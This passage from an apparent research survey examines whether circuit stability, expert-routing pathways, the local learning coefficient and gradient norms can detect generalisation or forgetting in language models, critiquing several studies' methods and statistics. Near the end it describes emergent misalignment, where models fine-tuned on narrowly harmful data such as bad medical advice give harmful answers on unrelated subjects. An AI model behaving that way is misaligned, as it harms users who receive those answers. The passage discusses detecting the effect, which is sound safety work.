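Circuit stability is a training-set measure only if researchers compute the circuits on training examples. Benchmark questions that the model has not trained on are held-out inputs, even if the researchers never look at the answers. Choosing the subtasks beforehand also matters, because someone who tried ten ways of dividing the task and reported the best could probably find a rise in stability in one of them.

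Networks trained on random answers would be one control. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) suggests another. It cites work showing that, without regularisation, a rounding failure in the step that turns logits into probabilities can prevent grokking, and that a more stable version of this step removes the failure. Two networks with the same data and starting weights could therefore differ only in this step, so that both memorise but only one generalises. The paper also shows that claims about grokking based on a single random start can mislead.

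All this would take little compute on addition modulo 97, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of how consistent circuits are and how they change during training.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific

Li and Subramani measured how consistently a model uses the same circuit across examples. They studied five models with two to four billion weights on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, multiple-choice questions about colours, an easy and a hard set of science questions, and a name task. In the name task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, and it has to answer "Mary".

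For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. Components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit S. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also disabled each task circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 separate examples. If a circuit is specific to addition, disabling it should harm addition more than disabling the circuit for another task does. The difference between these losses is the specificity gap. They did everything with two scoring methods, the integrated-gradient method that Sun also used and a newer one called relevance patching:

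| Components and scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur from example to example, but disabling another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as disabling that task's own circuit. Neuron-level circuits are much more specific to one task, but few of their neurons recur across examples.

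In some models, high reuse is nearly inevitable. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so each example's circuit can include 24. On addition, an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20, regardless of how the model uses them.

Reuse can also be high when a model has barely learned the task. In Gemma-2-2B it was above 90% on every task, including logical expressions, where the model got only 51 to 64% right, depending on the set of examples. Guessing would give 50%. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has generalised.

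The two scoring methods did not agree well either. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.36, and their whole-component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on de Varda and colleagues' scale. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so switching the method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. A rise in stability found with only one method might therefore not appear with the other.

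### Why reuse is not the same as stability

These results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they may seem. Reuse is measured by comparing single examples, and circuit stability by comparing averages over subtasks, so either can be high while the other is low.

Suppose that half of the sums in a task need a carry and half do not, and that the model uses entirely different components for the two kinds. Each of these components then appears in half of the examples' circuits, which is just enough to enter the task circuit, so reuse is 100%. Circuit stability could reveal the split, because it compares sums with a carry directly with sums without one. (At a threshold of 95% instead of 50%, reuse would fall to zero.)

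Now suppose half of the model's components each matter in a random 20% of the examples, and the others never matter. No component reaches the 50% threshold, so reuse is zero. But when averaged over hundreds of sums, the active components rank above the inactive ones, both for sums with a carry and for sums without one. The two rankings would have a correlation of about 0.86 even if the order among the active components were random.

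Low reuse of neurons is therefore compatible with high circuit stability, and high reuse of whole components is not evidence for it. The lack of specificity is a more serious problem. If unrelated tasks already share most of their circuits, two subtasks of the same task may have similar circuits long before the model generalises, which leaves little room for stability to rise. Some room evidently remains, since Sun found correlations below 0.6 between many kinds of addition in Gemma-2-2b. But a researcher who sees stability rise should check that similarity between unrelated tasks has not risen by the same amount. If it has, the change may reflect general-purpose circuits and have nothing to do with the task.

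### Reuse during pretraining

Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.2 billion weights, from a training run of about four trillion tokens. They used 500 examples per task and counted a component only if it appeared in at least 95% of the examples' circuits, so these figures are not comparable with the 88.6% above. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. Most of the fall came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse stayed at or below 26% on every task.

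Accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks stayed near chance for most of that stage, so the model was not generalising on them and there was no reason for stability to rise. The fall in consistency therefore does not contradict the hypothesis, even though the model was presumably getting better at language.

The early peak may not mean much. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. A model with little training might process every prompt in much the same way, so the same components would rank highest each time. Grokking experiments partly avoid this problem because the network answers its training examples correctly long before it generalises.

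The end of the OLMo run is more informative. The developers finished training on about 51 billion tokens of curated data, and Li and Subramani examined two versions of this final stage. Accuracy rose from 2 to 37% on addition, from 27 to 60% on the easier science questions and from 38 to 98% on the questions about colours. Reuse on the colour questions also rose, from at most 15% to between 30 and 33%. Li and Subramani report no such rise for the other two tasks, and on the name task reuse fell to 7%. These results give at best weak support to the idea that circuits become more consistent as a model learns. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show whether reuse or accuracy changed first, and most of the prompts came from existing benchmarks, not from a sample of OLMo's training text.

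### Components change while the method stays the same

Tigges and colleagues had far more checkpoints, 154 for each model in the Pythia family, which EleutherAI released for studying training. They tracked circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion training tokens. They did most of their detailed work on the name task.

In a model with 160 million weights, they found that the finished circuit works in three steps:

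1. Some attention heads detect that one of the names has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group of heads copies the remaining name to the output, while some others lower the probability of the repeated one.

They then measured how much the model relied on each step at earlier checkpoints by disabling the connections involved in that step. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The scores did not change dramatically at any point, in this model or in the larger ones.

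The heads that carried out the steps did change. One of them began copying names after about four billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for another skill, finding the next item in a sequence, lost that role late in training as a different head took it up. Task performance stayed roughly constant throughout, so comparing each checkpoint's circuit with the previous one would have shown large changes while the model was neither learning nor forgetting the task.

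This problem affects circuit stability less because stability compares subtasks at the same checkpoint. If a new head takes over for every kind of sentence at once, stability does not change. If it takes over for some kinds first, stability dips and then recovers, and anyone applying the hypothesis would mistake the dip for forgetting. Tigges and colleagues did not divide their tasks into subtasks, so it isn't known which happens.

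Circuits can also shrink without any change in accuracy. For subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys", *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts the fewest neurons that are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for getting the verb right. In most runs, this number fell through early training and levelled off around halfway, while performance stayed constant. The important neurons stayed mostly the same, unlike the heads in the name task. By contrast, *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that the neurons responsible for a code model's behaviour kept changing even though the behaviour had settled.

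In two training runs of a 410-million-weight Pythia model, the agreement circuits grew substantially instead of shrinking. Earlier researchers had already singled out these two runs because their loss spiked and they then did badly on benchmarks. A growing circuit might therefore be a useful sign that training has gone wrong. Circuit shrinkage can't show when generalisation begins, because circuits keep shrinking long after the model has learned the rule.

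### Circuits that settle while a model learns facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, describe a change that looks closer to a transition. They took four finished models with up to about 1.3 billion weights and continued training them on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, city, university, subject and employer. At each checkpoint they located the circuit that recalls these facts and measured how unevenly importance was spread over its connections. If P(e) is the share of the total importance that belongs to connection e, the entropy of the circuit is

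$$H=-\sum_e P(e)\log P(e).$$

Four equally important connections give an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the importance and the others for 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17.

In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. The turning point came after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium, and one each in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. The circuits also grew steadily more similar to the final circuit, but more slowly after the same turning points. Ou and colleagues call the period before the turning point "formation" and the period after it "optimisation".

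To test whether the turning point matters, they took the set of connections from each of four checkpoints of GPT-2 Small and ran it with the weights from all the other checkpoints. None of the sets improved during formation. All improved during optimisation, but by the end those from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it. Training apparently establishes the right connections first and then improves how well they work.

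An early-warning measure would need events to happen in this order. Entropy is also practical because it can be computed at each checkpoint during training, whereas similarity to the final circuit can be computed only afterwards. Ou and colleagues suggest tracking the circuit's state to guide training, but leave this to future work.

However, their models were learning arbitrary facts. A model cannot work out an invented person's birth date from other people's biographies, so answering correctly depends largely on having stored it. Recalling the fact when the question is worded differently is a modest kind of generalisation, but there is no rule to discover. The shift from formation to optimisation can evidently happen while a model is mainly memorising, so a circuit that settles down does not prove that the model is generalising. Circuit stability could have the same weakness, since memorised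 answers can also share a circuit.

### Accuracy without the circuit, and the circuit without accuracy

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a network develops a general internal method at the same time as it reaches high accuracy on new questions. The task was to combine two facts. For example, a model that knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. The intended method is to work out "Michelle" internally, then look up her birth year.

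The researchers generated 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The training set contained every fact on its own, but its two-step questions involved only 38,000 of them. The test consisted of two-step questions that involved the remaining 2,000. They used a transformer that applies the same weights in successive layers, because ordinary transformers struggle to combine facts in this way. At each checkpoint, they checked whether the intermediate entity could be decoded from the activity of the middle layers.

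The network fitted its training set by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to find the intermediate entity consistently in the test questions, but its answers became reliably correct only after a million steps. The first half of the method was therefore in place long before accuracy reached its final level, which resembles the early growth of the circular method in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition. He and colleagues observed this progress on test questions and had to know the correct intermediate entity, so it is not a training-set measure.

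They then added training questions that combined reserved facts with ordinary ones:

| Added training questions | Intermediate entity found | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | High, after a long delay |
| Reserved facts in the first step and in the second | Yes | High, within 300,000 steps |
| Reserved facts in the second step only | No | High, after a delay that looks like grokking |

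The network used the intended route without a prolonged grokking phase when both kinds of question were added. With only the second kind, it produced a typical grokking curve without using that route, which he and colleagues call "fake" grokking. They acknowledge that they tried only a few data mixtures and don't know which ones cause it in general.

The trained networks were then taught 2,000 new facts and asked two-step questions that mixed new and old ones. A network that had grokked by the intended route could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. A network without that route memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Inspecting the circuit therefore helped predict further generalisation in a way the original test accuracy did not, which is a good argument for studying circuits even when held-out data are available. However, even the network with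 the intended route failed when the new fact was needed in the second step, so finding the circuit did not guarantee further generalisation.

The most troubling finding for the workshop hypothesis is that networks used the same path for ordinary two-step questions, like those in the training set, whether or not they had grokked. This path formed early in training. He et al. conclude that grokking gradually connects the reserved facts to a path that already exists. If so, a circuit computed on the two-step training questions might hardly change while accuracy on the test questions climbs.

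This may not be a refutation. Finding the intermediate entity is a coarse description of a path, and the scores of individual connections could still shift. The test questions also differ in kind from the training questions, which makes them a harder test than ordinary held-out data. A different division of the training set might also reveal the change. The reserved facts appear in the training set as single-step questions, so one could check whether their circuits become more like those of the other facts. This would need no held-out data, because one can tell from the training set which facts never appear in combinations.

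### Forgetting

The other half of the hypothesis is that stability falls when a model forgets. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model forgets less when more of its original circuit survives. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-weight model, on science questions, either by having it imitate correct answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers. Imitation taught the new task faster but damaged more of the model's earlier abilities.

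In the runs that learned the new task best, 59.0% of the attention heads in the original circuit remained in the circuit after imitation, compared with 72.5% after reinforcement learning. The model forgot less under reinforcement learning even though its outputs changed more, so changes in the circuit tracked forgetting better than changes in the outputs did.

The original circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of the model's total, so even unrelated circuits of this size would share many heads. In the paper's overall comparison, the circuit after imitation had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original ones, while a random choice of 265 heads would have kept 46%. The circuit after reinforcement learning kept 68%, compared with 51% for a random choice. Reinforcement learning clearly preserved more of the original circuit than imitation did, and the circuit after imitation resembled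 the original only slightly more than a random one would.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also located the circuits with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but measured forgetting on common sense, factual accuracy, following instructions and programming. The result therefore links damage in the chemistry circuits to losses in other abilities. This may be because the heads serve many purposes, as Li and Subramani's findings would suggest, or because imitation changes more of the model.

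*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts* (2026) tracks the circuits for concepts that a model may be forgetting. As training moved on to new subjects, several measures of these circuits' structure first increased, then gradually decreased and levelled off. The model forgot most the concepts it had learned most strongly. The initial rise does not obviously fit a simple rule that circuit stability falls when a model forgets, although these measures describe a circuit's shape and not its similarity across subtasks. To test that rule directly, researchers would have to compute circuit stability on the task that the model is forgetting and check whether it falls when accuracy does.

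## Observing language models as they train

Developers train a large language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so researchers looking for grokking in such a model need new definitions of memorising and generalising. The main attempt is *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the final version of the 2025 study that found different delays for different groups of training data. It proposes two training-set measures for a seven-billion-weight model, both based on the routes that training texts take through the model.

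### Routes through a mixture of experts

The model is OLMoE. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, describe its training, and they released its data along with a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps. It is a mixture-of-experts model: each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks, called experts, and only eight of them process any given token. A router, which is a single matrix of weights, scores every expert for the token and picks the top eight. The output of the layer is

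$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }8} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i and $g_i(x)$ is its routing weight, the score converted into a probability. About 1.3 billion of the 6.9 billion weights take part in processing each token. The experts chosen in successive layers form a route that anyone can record. An ordinary ("dense") transformer has no such record, because every token passes through all the weights.

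Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 5.1 trillion tokens, about 1.3 passes through the data. Li and colleagues took ten of the more than 200 available checkpoints. These ten are evenly spaced between steps 5,000 and 1,100,000, about 120,000 steps, or 500 billion tokens, apart.

### What counts as memorised

Li and colleagues drew 10,000 training texts for each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry) and computed the loss on each text at every checkpoint. A text counts as memorised from checkpoint t if its loss satisfies two conditions at t and at all later checkpoints:

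$$\ell(t')\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell(t')-\ell(T)|\le 0.05 \quad\text{for all } t'\ge t,$$

where T is the last checkpoint. They set the threshold ε separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the end of training.

This condition is much weaker than memorisation in a grokking experiment, where the training loss is close to zero. In the robustness checks, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0 nats per token. At such losses the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only 14 to 22%, so it could not recite the text.

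In many cases the model had not yet trained on the text. By step 5,000 it had processed 20 billion of the roughly four trillion tokens in the collection, about half a per cent, so nearly all the texts counted as "memorised" at that checkpoint were probably still new to it. A low loss on new text is a form of generalisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation, but they distinguish it from success on new tasks. The delay they study is therefore mostly between two kinds of generalisation, predicting text on a subject and answering questions about it, and differs from the delay seen in modular arithmetic.

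Another doubt is whether the common-sense texts were in the training set. They come from the books section of Dolma, an open collection of text, but the training sources listed in Muennighoff and colleagues include no books apart from Wikibooks, a site of free textbooks. Unless the same books also appeared on web pages in the training set, the model never trained on them, and a measure computed on them is not a training-set measure.

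The rule also compares every loss with the loss at the end of the run, so it works only after training is over. Both route measures use only memorised texts, so monitoring a model in real time, as Li and colleagues recommend, would require another way to choose the texts.

### Delayed leaps in accuracy

To measure generalisation, Li and colleagues lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmarks. They argue that ordinary testing takes a lot of compute because of this extra step, which is one reason to want a substitute. The step does matter for mathematics. The finished OLMoE solved 3% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and 40.5% after Muennighoff and colleagues had trained it to follow instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same training raised its score only from 49.8 to 51.4%, so researchers could skip the step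 for tests of that kind.

The researchers then grouped the training texts by the checkpoint at which the model had memorised them, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which it kept answering correctly. An automatic procedure matched groups of texts to groups of questions with similar content. In four of the mathematics pairs, accuracy rose sharply 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps after the loss had settled. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. These delays correspond to one, three, three and four intervals between checkpoints.

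Sorting the questions this way produces a leap almost automatically. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin at each of ten checkpoints. It will get about one question in 16 wrong at the seventh checkpoint and right at the eighth, ninth and tenth. Plotted together, these questions show an accuracy of zero at the seventh checkpoint and 100% from the eighth, although the model has learned nothing. The study's actual rule tolerates one later error, and most benchmark questions are harder to guess, so chance is unlikely to explain all the gains. But the steepness of the curves is weak evidence of how suddenly the model learned. The study also concentrates on questions the model eventually gets right, so it leaves out cases where the training texts settled and no skill followed.

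### Measuring the routes

The first measure compares the routes of different texts. For each layer, Li and colleagues average the routing weights over all tokens in a text, then list the experts from highest weight to lowest until their weights add up to 0.7. Joining the lists from all layers gives the text's pathway. The distance between two pathways is their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3 and 5, that layer adds 1 to the distance.

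The average distance between texts was low at the start of training, when nearly all of them took the same route. It rose as the routes diverged, then fell after the model had memorised the texts. The fall was steepest in the early layers, but the distance grew in the last layer. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the model has begun to process related texts by common methods. A low distance is therefore ambiguous by itself, since it occurs early in training as well as after the model has learned a lot.

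The second measure, which they call pathway consistency, follows a single text from layer to layer. Each expert has a row of numbers in the router's matrix, and averaging these rows by routing weight gives a vector $e_\ell$ for layer ℓ. With L layers, the measure is

$$C=1-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(e_\ell,e_{\ell+1})}{\max_{\ell}\cos(e_\ell,e_{\ell+1})}.$$

The printed formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the similarities between neighbouring layers are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, then C is 0. If they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, C is 0.5. So C is low when the route is even and high when it is erratic, as Li and colleagues state. Because the formula divides by the largest similarity, C measures how even the similarities are rather than how strong they are, so three weak similarities of 0.1 also give a C of 0.

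In the results, C rises with accuracy. Li and colleagues interpret the rise as smoother routing, but by their formula it would mean more erratic routing. Perhaps they plotted the average similarity without subtracting it from 1, in which case the interpretation is right and the formula is wrong. Otherwise the routes became less consistent as the model improved, which would contradict their account. Nothing in the paper shows which is true. The axis labels in one scatter plot also appear to be swapped, since distance runs from 0.30 to 0.32 and consistency from 680 to 690.

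### Correlation with accuracy

These are the correlations with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
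| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The route measures look far better than the losses, but a correlation within a single run may reflect only a shared trend. For example, the numbers from 1 to 8 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares, as do the numbers from 1 to 5.

The table is based on very few data points. The 2025 version by Li and colleagues mentions a regression on five checkpoints, and the published rank correlations are consistent with samples this small. Five checkpoints give a rank correlation of 0.9747, the value for common sense, if both series are in the same order apart from one tie. Six checkpoints give 0.9856, the value for consistency on code, in the same case.

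The choice of checkpoints also depended on test accuracy, so a developer without test data could not make the same choice. The correlations include only checkpoints from when accuracy in a domain begins a sustained rise. Within that stretch, ordering checkpoints by number of training steps must nearly match ordering them by accuracy, so training steps would have been the obvious baseline, but the table does not include it. Leaving out the early checkpoints also removes the period when distance was low and accuracy was poor.

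Routing moves steadily towards its final choices during training. Muennighoff and colleagues report that up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices matched its final ones by step 5,000, and up to about 80% matched when training was 40% complete. Choosing at random would give 12.5%. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports the same trend in another open mixture-of-experts model, where most layers passed 70% agreement by the midpoint. A quantity calculated from the routes is therefore likely to show a trend even if it is unrelated to generalisation.

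Training and validation loss were weak baselines. The validation texts came from different collections than the training texts (such as LeetCode problems for code), so they are not held-out data in the usual sense. In the plotted comparison, validation loss stayed very close to 2.7 nats throughout, so there was little but noise to correlate with. If the training loss was computed on the memorised texts, the selection rule also limits how much it can change.

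A better test would compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, instead of levels, to see whether accuracy rises unusually fast when distance falls unusually fast. Five checkpoints provide only four such changes, but the 200 or so that Muennighoff and colleagues released would provide enough for a serious answer.

### The defence against a general drift

Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if distance fell only because the router was stabilising or balancing its experts better, it should also fall between unrelated texts. They measured the distance between mathematics texts and code, and found that it fluctuated with no downward trend. This control makes a uniform change in all routing an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the fall within a domain follows accuracy more closely than it follows time.

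The control also raises doubt about whether mathematics texts have come to share methods of their own. If they had, two mathematics texts should take clearly more similar routes than a mathematics text and a piece of code. But distances within mathematics run from about 520 to 550, which almost completely overlaps the range of roughly 515 to 545 between mathematics and code. Distances within code run from about 505 to 530.

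In a second check, they compared pathway distance with routing entropy, which is high when the model spreads its work evenly over the experts. Over 141,530 pairs of texts the correlation was 0.24, so entropy explained about 6% of the variation in distance. But the average distance shifts by only a few per cent over training, which is probably much less than the differences between pairs at any one checkpoint, so entropy could still account for most of that shift. Their remaining checks show that distance still falls with other thresholds for memorisation and for listing experts, and that the correlations hold after a change in the instruction training.

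Li and colleagues repeated the study on nanoMoE, a model with 55 million weights that they trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text. As before, distance fell and consistency rose after memorisation. Across four common-sense benchmarks, the correlations with accuracy ran from −0.81 to −1.00 for distance and from 0.88 to 1.00 for consistency. They say they evaluated ten checkpoints, yet every rank correlation they report is a multiple of 0.1. Five checkpoints without ties always give such values, but ten would almost never do so.

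The replication therefore shows that the trends also occur outside OLMoE, but like the OLMoE study it lacks a control that memorises without generalising. A model this small would have been ideal for one. One could train a copy repeatedly on the same text, with its words in random order, until the loss is low, and see whether the distance falls there too. Without such runs, the measures' false-alarm rate is unknown.

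### A bound for fixed routes

For theoretical support, Li and colleagues prove a bound for a single mixture-of-experts layer. With probability 1 − δ, its expected squared error on new inputs is at most

$$\frac{C_1\lambda^2}{n}\,y^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-2}y+C_2\left(\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),\qquad d=\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big).$$

Here y lists the n training labels, σ² is the variance of their noise, λ sets the penalty on weight changes, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The matrix H measures how similarly the layer treats each pair of examples. An entry is large if both examples use the same experts and those experts respond to them similarly. The effective dimension d is roughly the number of independent patterns the layer can fit.

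With four examples and λ = 0.1, d is 3.6 if each example has its own experts, because H then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If all four share the same experts, which respond to them identically, every entry of H is 1 and d falls to 0.98. The lower d shrinks the second term of the bound, and shared routes help in this sense.

The first term can move the other way. If the four labels are 1, −1, 1 and −1, a layer that treats all the examples alike cannot fit them, and the first term (leaving out C₁) rises from 0.008 to 1. If the four labels are equal, it falls to 0.0006. Sharing a pathway helps only when examples need the same treatment, so a drop in pathway distance does not by itself tighten the bound.

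The theorem's assumptions also do not hold in OLMoE. The proof requires a fixed router, but the study is about routes that change. The proof also assumes that the experts' weights stay very close to their starting values, so that the layer behaves like a linear model. To link the theorem to their measure, Li and colleagues trained small models with 16 experts and various frozen random routers, and found that pathway distance correlated with effective dimension, d. This supports using pathway distance as a rough guide to d in such models, but not the claim that a falling d causes a language model to generalise.

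### Do shared routes mean shared methods?

Other work on mixture-of-experts models gives some reason to study whole paths. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that single experts in six such models handle many kinds of tokens, but that the path through successive experts groups tokens by function. A colon takes one path when it introduces a list and another when it separates hours from minutes. These findings suggest that averaging over all the tokens in a text, as Li, Fan and Zhou do, blurs the distinctions that make a path informative.

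*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a more sceptical account. Since a router is a linear map, two inputs use similar experts if and only if the model's internal representations of them are similar. A fall in pathway distance then means that the representations have moved closer together. The paper also found that, in the deeper layers, texts with unrelated meanings are sent to nearly identical sets of experts. Similar routes are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a common method for a particular kind of problem.

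There is some causal evidence that routing matters. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, retrained only the routers of finished models so that each example was routed more like similar examples, and benchmark performance improved. But the model had already answered those similar examples correctly, so the result supports copying successful routes rather than making routes more alike in general.

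Dense models show a similar pattern, as they should if representations drive the routes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how many directions the internal activity of OLMo-2 and Pythia models effectively occupies at successive checkpoints, and found three phases at all depths. *Logic Before Language* (2026) calls these phases warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. They resemble the divergence and later convergence of routes in OLMoE, which suggests that the convergence may be a general feature of language-model training. If so, it would be a poor way to tell when a model acquires any particular skill.

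### Changes between checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss an early transition. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of training steps. Two quantities that describe how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer jumped together between steps 256 and 512, in the first half per cent of the run. Li and colleagues would have missed a similarly early transition in OLMoE, because their second checkpoint comes more than a tenth of the way through its training.

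One of these quantities would have been misleading by itself, because its value before training was already typical of the later phase. Only the other distinguished the untrained model from a model in that phase. The paper interprets the jump as a phase transition, like the onset of grokking, but a jump between two checkpoints shows only that something changed quickly.

Newer studies use more checkpoints from early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 checkpoints for each Pythia model, 20 of them before step 10,000. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) used 26 for each of four OLMo-2 models, with one every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000. The second paper also describes a phase in which a measure of consistency could easily mislead. In controlled experiments, models learning to compare things such as countries relied for a time on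 how often the names appear in text. A model in that phase applies the same wrong method to every question.

Some measures may show no jump even with more checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a sudden change in accuracy can come from parts that all change gradually, so a smooth internal curve and a steep accuracy curve can both be correct.

### Stages in the learning coefficient

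The local learning coefficient, which roughly counts the directions in weight space that affect the loss, fell as small networks grokked. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout the training of a language model with about three million weights. They smoothed the curve, looked for plateaus where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, and used these to divide training into stages. Only then did they look for changes in the model's behaviour and structure:

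| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token began to form, and the coefficient fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to continue repeated text |
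| From 17,000 | No significant change found |

Unlike restricted loss, the method requires no knowledge of what the model is learning. Four of the five stages matched a recognisable development, and runs from other random starts divided into similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues found that the attention heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs.

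The motivation comes from a trade-off in Bayesian theory. With n examples, a region of weight space with loss L and coefficient λ has a score of approximately

$$F=nL+\lambda\log n,$$

and the region with the lowest score receives most of the probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has 0.49 and 20. The simple one wins until n reaches about 9,100, when the complex one suddenly takes over. This explains why learning might proceed in jumps, each to a solution with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. But here too, as with grokking, the Bayesian argument does not describe how a single network trains. Hoogland and colleagues say that nobody has a full account of the stages in which the coefficient falls.

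The main difficulty in using the coefficient to detect generalisation is that a rise or fall has no fixed meaning. In grokking, a fall accompanied success on new examples. But Hoogland and colleagues also studied a small transformer that infers a linear relation from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell over two long stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while its predictions for unusually large inputs got worse. The model had become simpler, because many weights in one component had shrunk to zero and its outputs no longer depended on them.

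A researcher can therefore use a stage boundary to decide where to look, but still has to find out what changed, which can be hard. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied the same stages with a related technique, which measures how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. It lists the main developments of the fifth stage as undetermined. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied the coefficient to more transformers that infer linear relations, and found an early plateau in nearly all of them. It adds no evidence about language models.

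The plateaus are also easiest to identify afterwards, because smoothing a curve and finding where it levels off both use later checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues present their results as two case studies and expect only large changes to produce separate plateaus. A bigger model acquires many skills at once, so the coefficient for the whole model might not show when it acquires any one of them.

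### Gradient peaks during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can produce unwanted generalisation. A model fine-tuned on data that is harmful in one narrow way, such as bad medical advice, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and developers cannot detect this from the model's loss on the medical examples.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a peak in the gradient norm as a sign of a sudden turn to broad misalignment. The gradient norm measures how strongly the current training examples push on the weights. The training program has to compute the gradient anyway, so measuring its norm takes almost no extra computation and needs no test questions. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) used the model's answers to date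 the change and found that it came later than the peak.

A peak that reliably came before the change would give developers time to stop the run. But a developer who mistook the peak for the change itself, and tested the model immediately afterwards, might find normal answers and wrongly conclude that the data were safe.

Gradients can spike for ordinary reasons, such as an unusual batch or a learning rate that is too high, and Golwala's gradient-based alarm for grokking was unreliable. Using the peak as an alarm would require knowing how often it also appears when the fine-tuning data are harmless, and how much the gap varies between runs. Until someone has measured both, developers should keep testing the model on unrelated subjects until the run ends, whether or not they see a peak.

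## Using a training-set measure in practice

A few dozen held-out examples are enough to show a large jump in accuracy, so most developers do not need a training-set measure. It is most clearly useful when labels are scarce, as in medicine.

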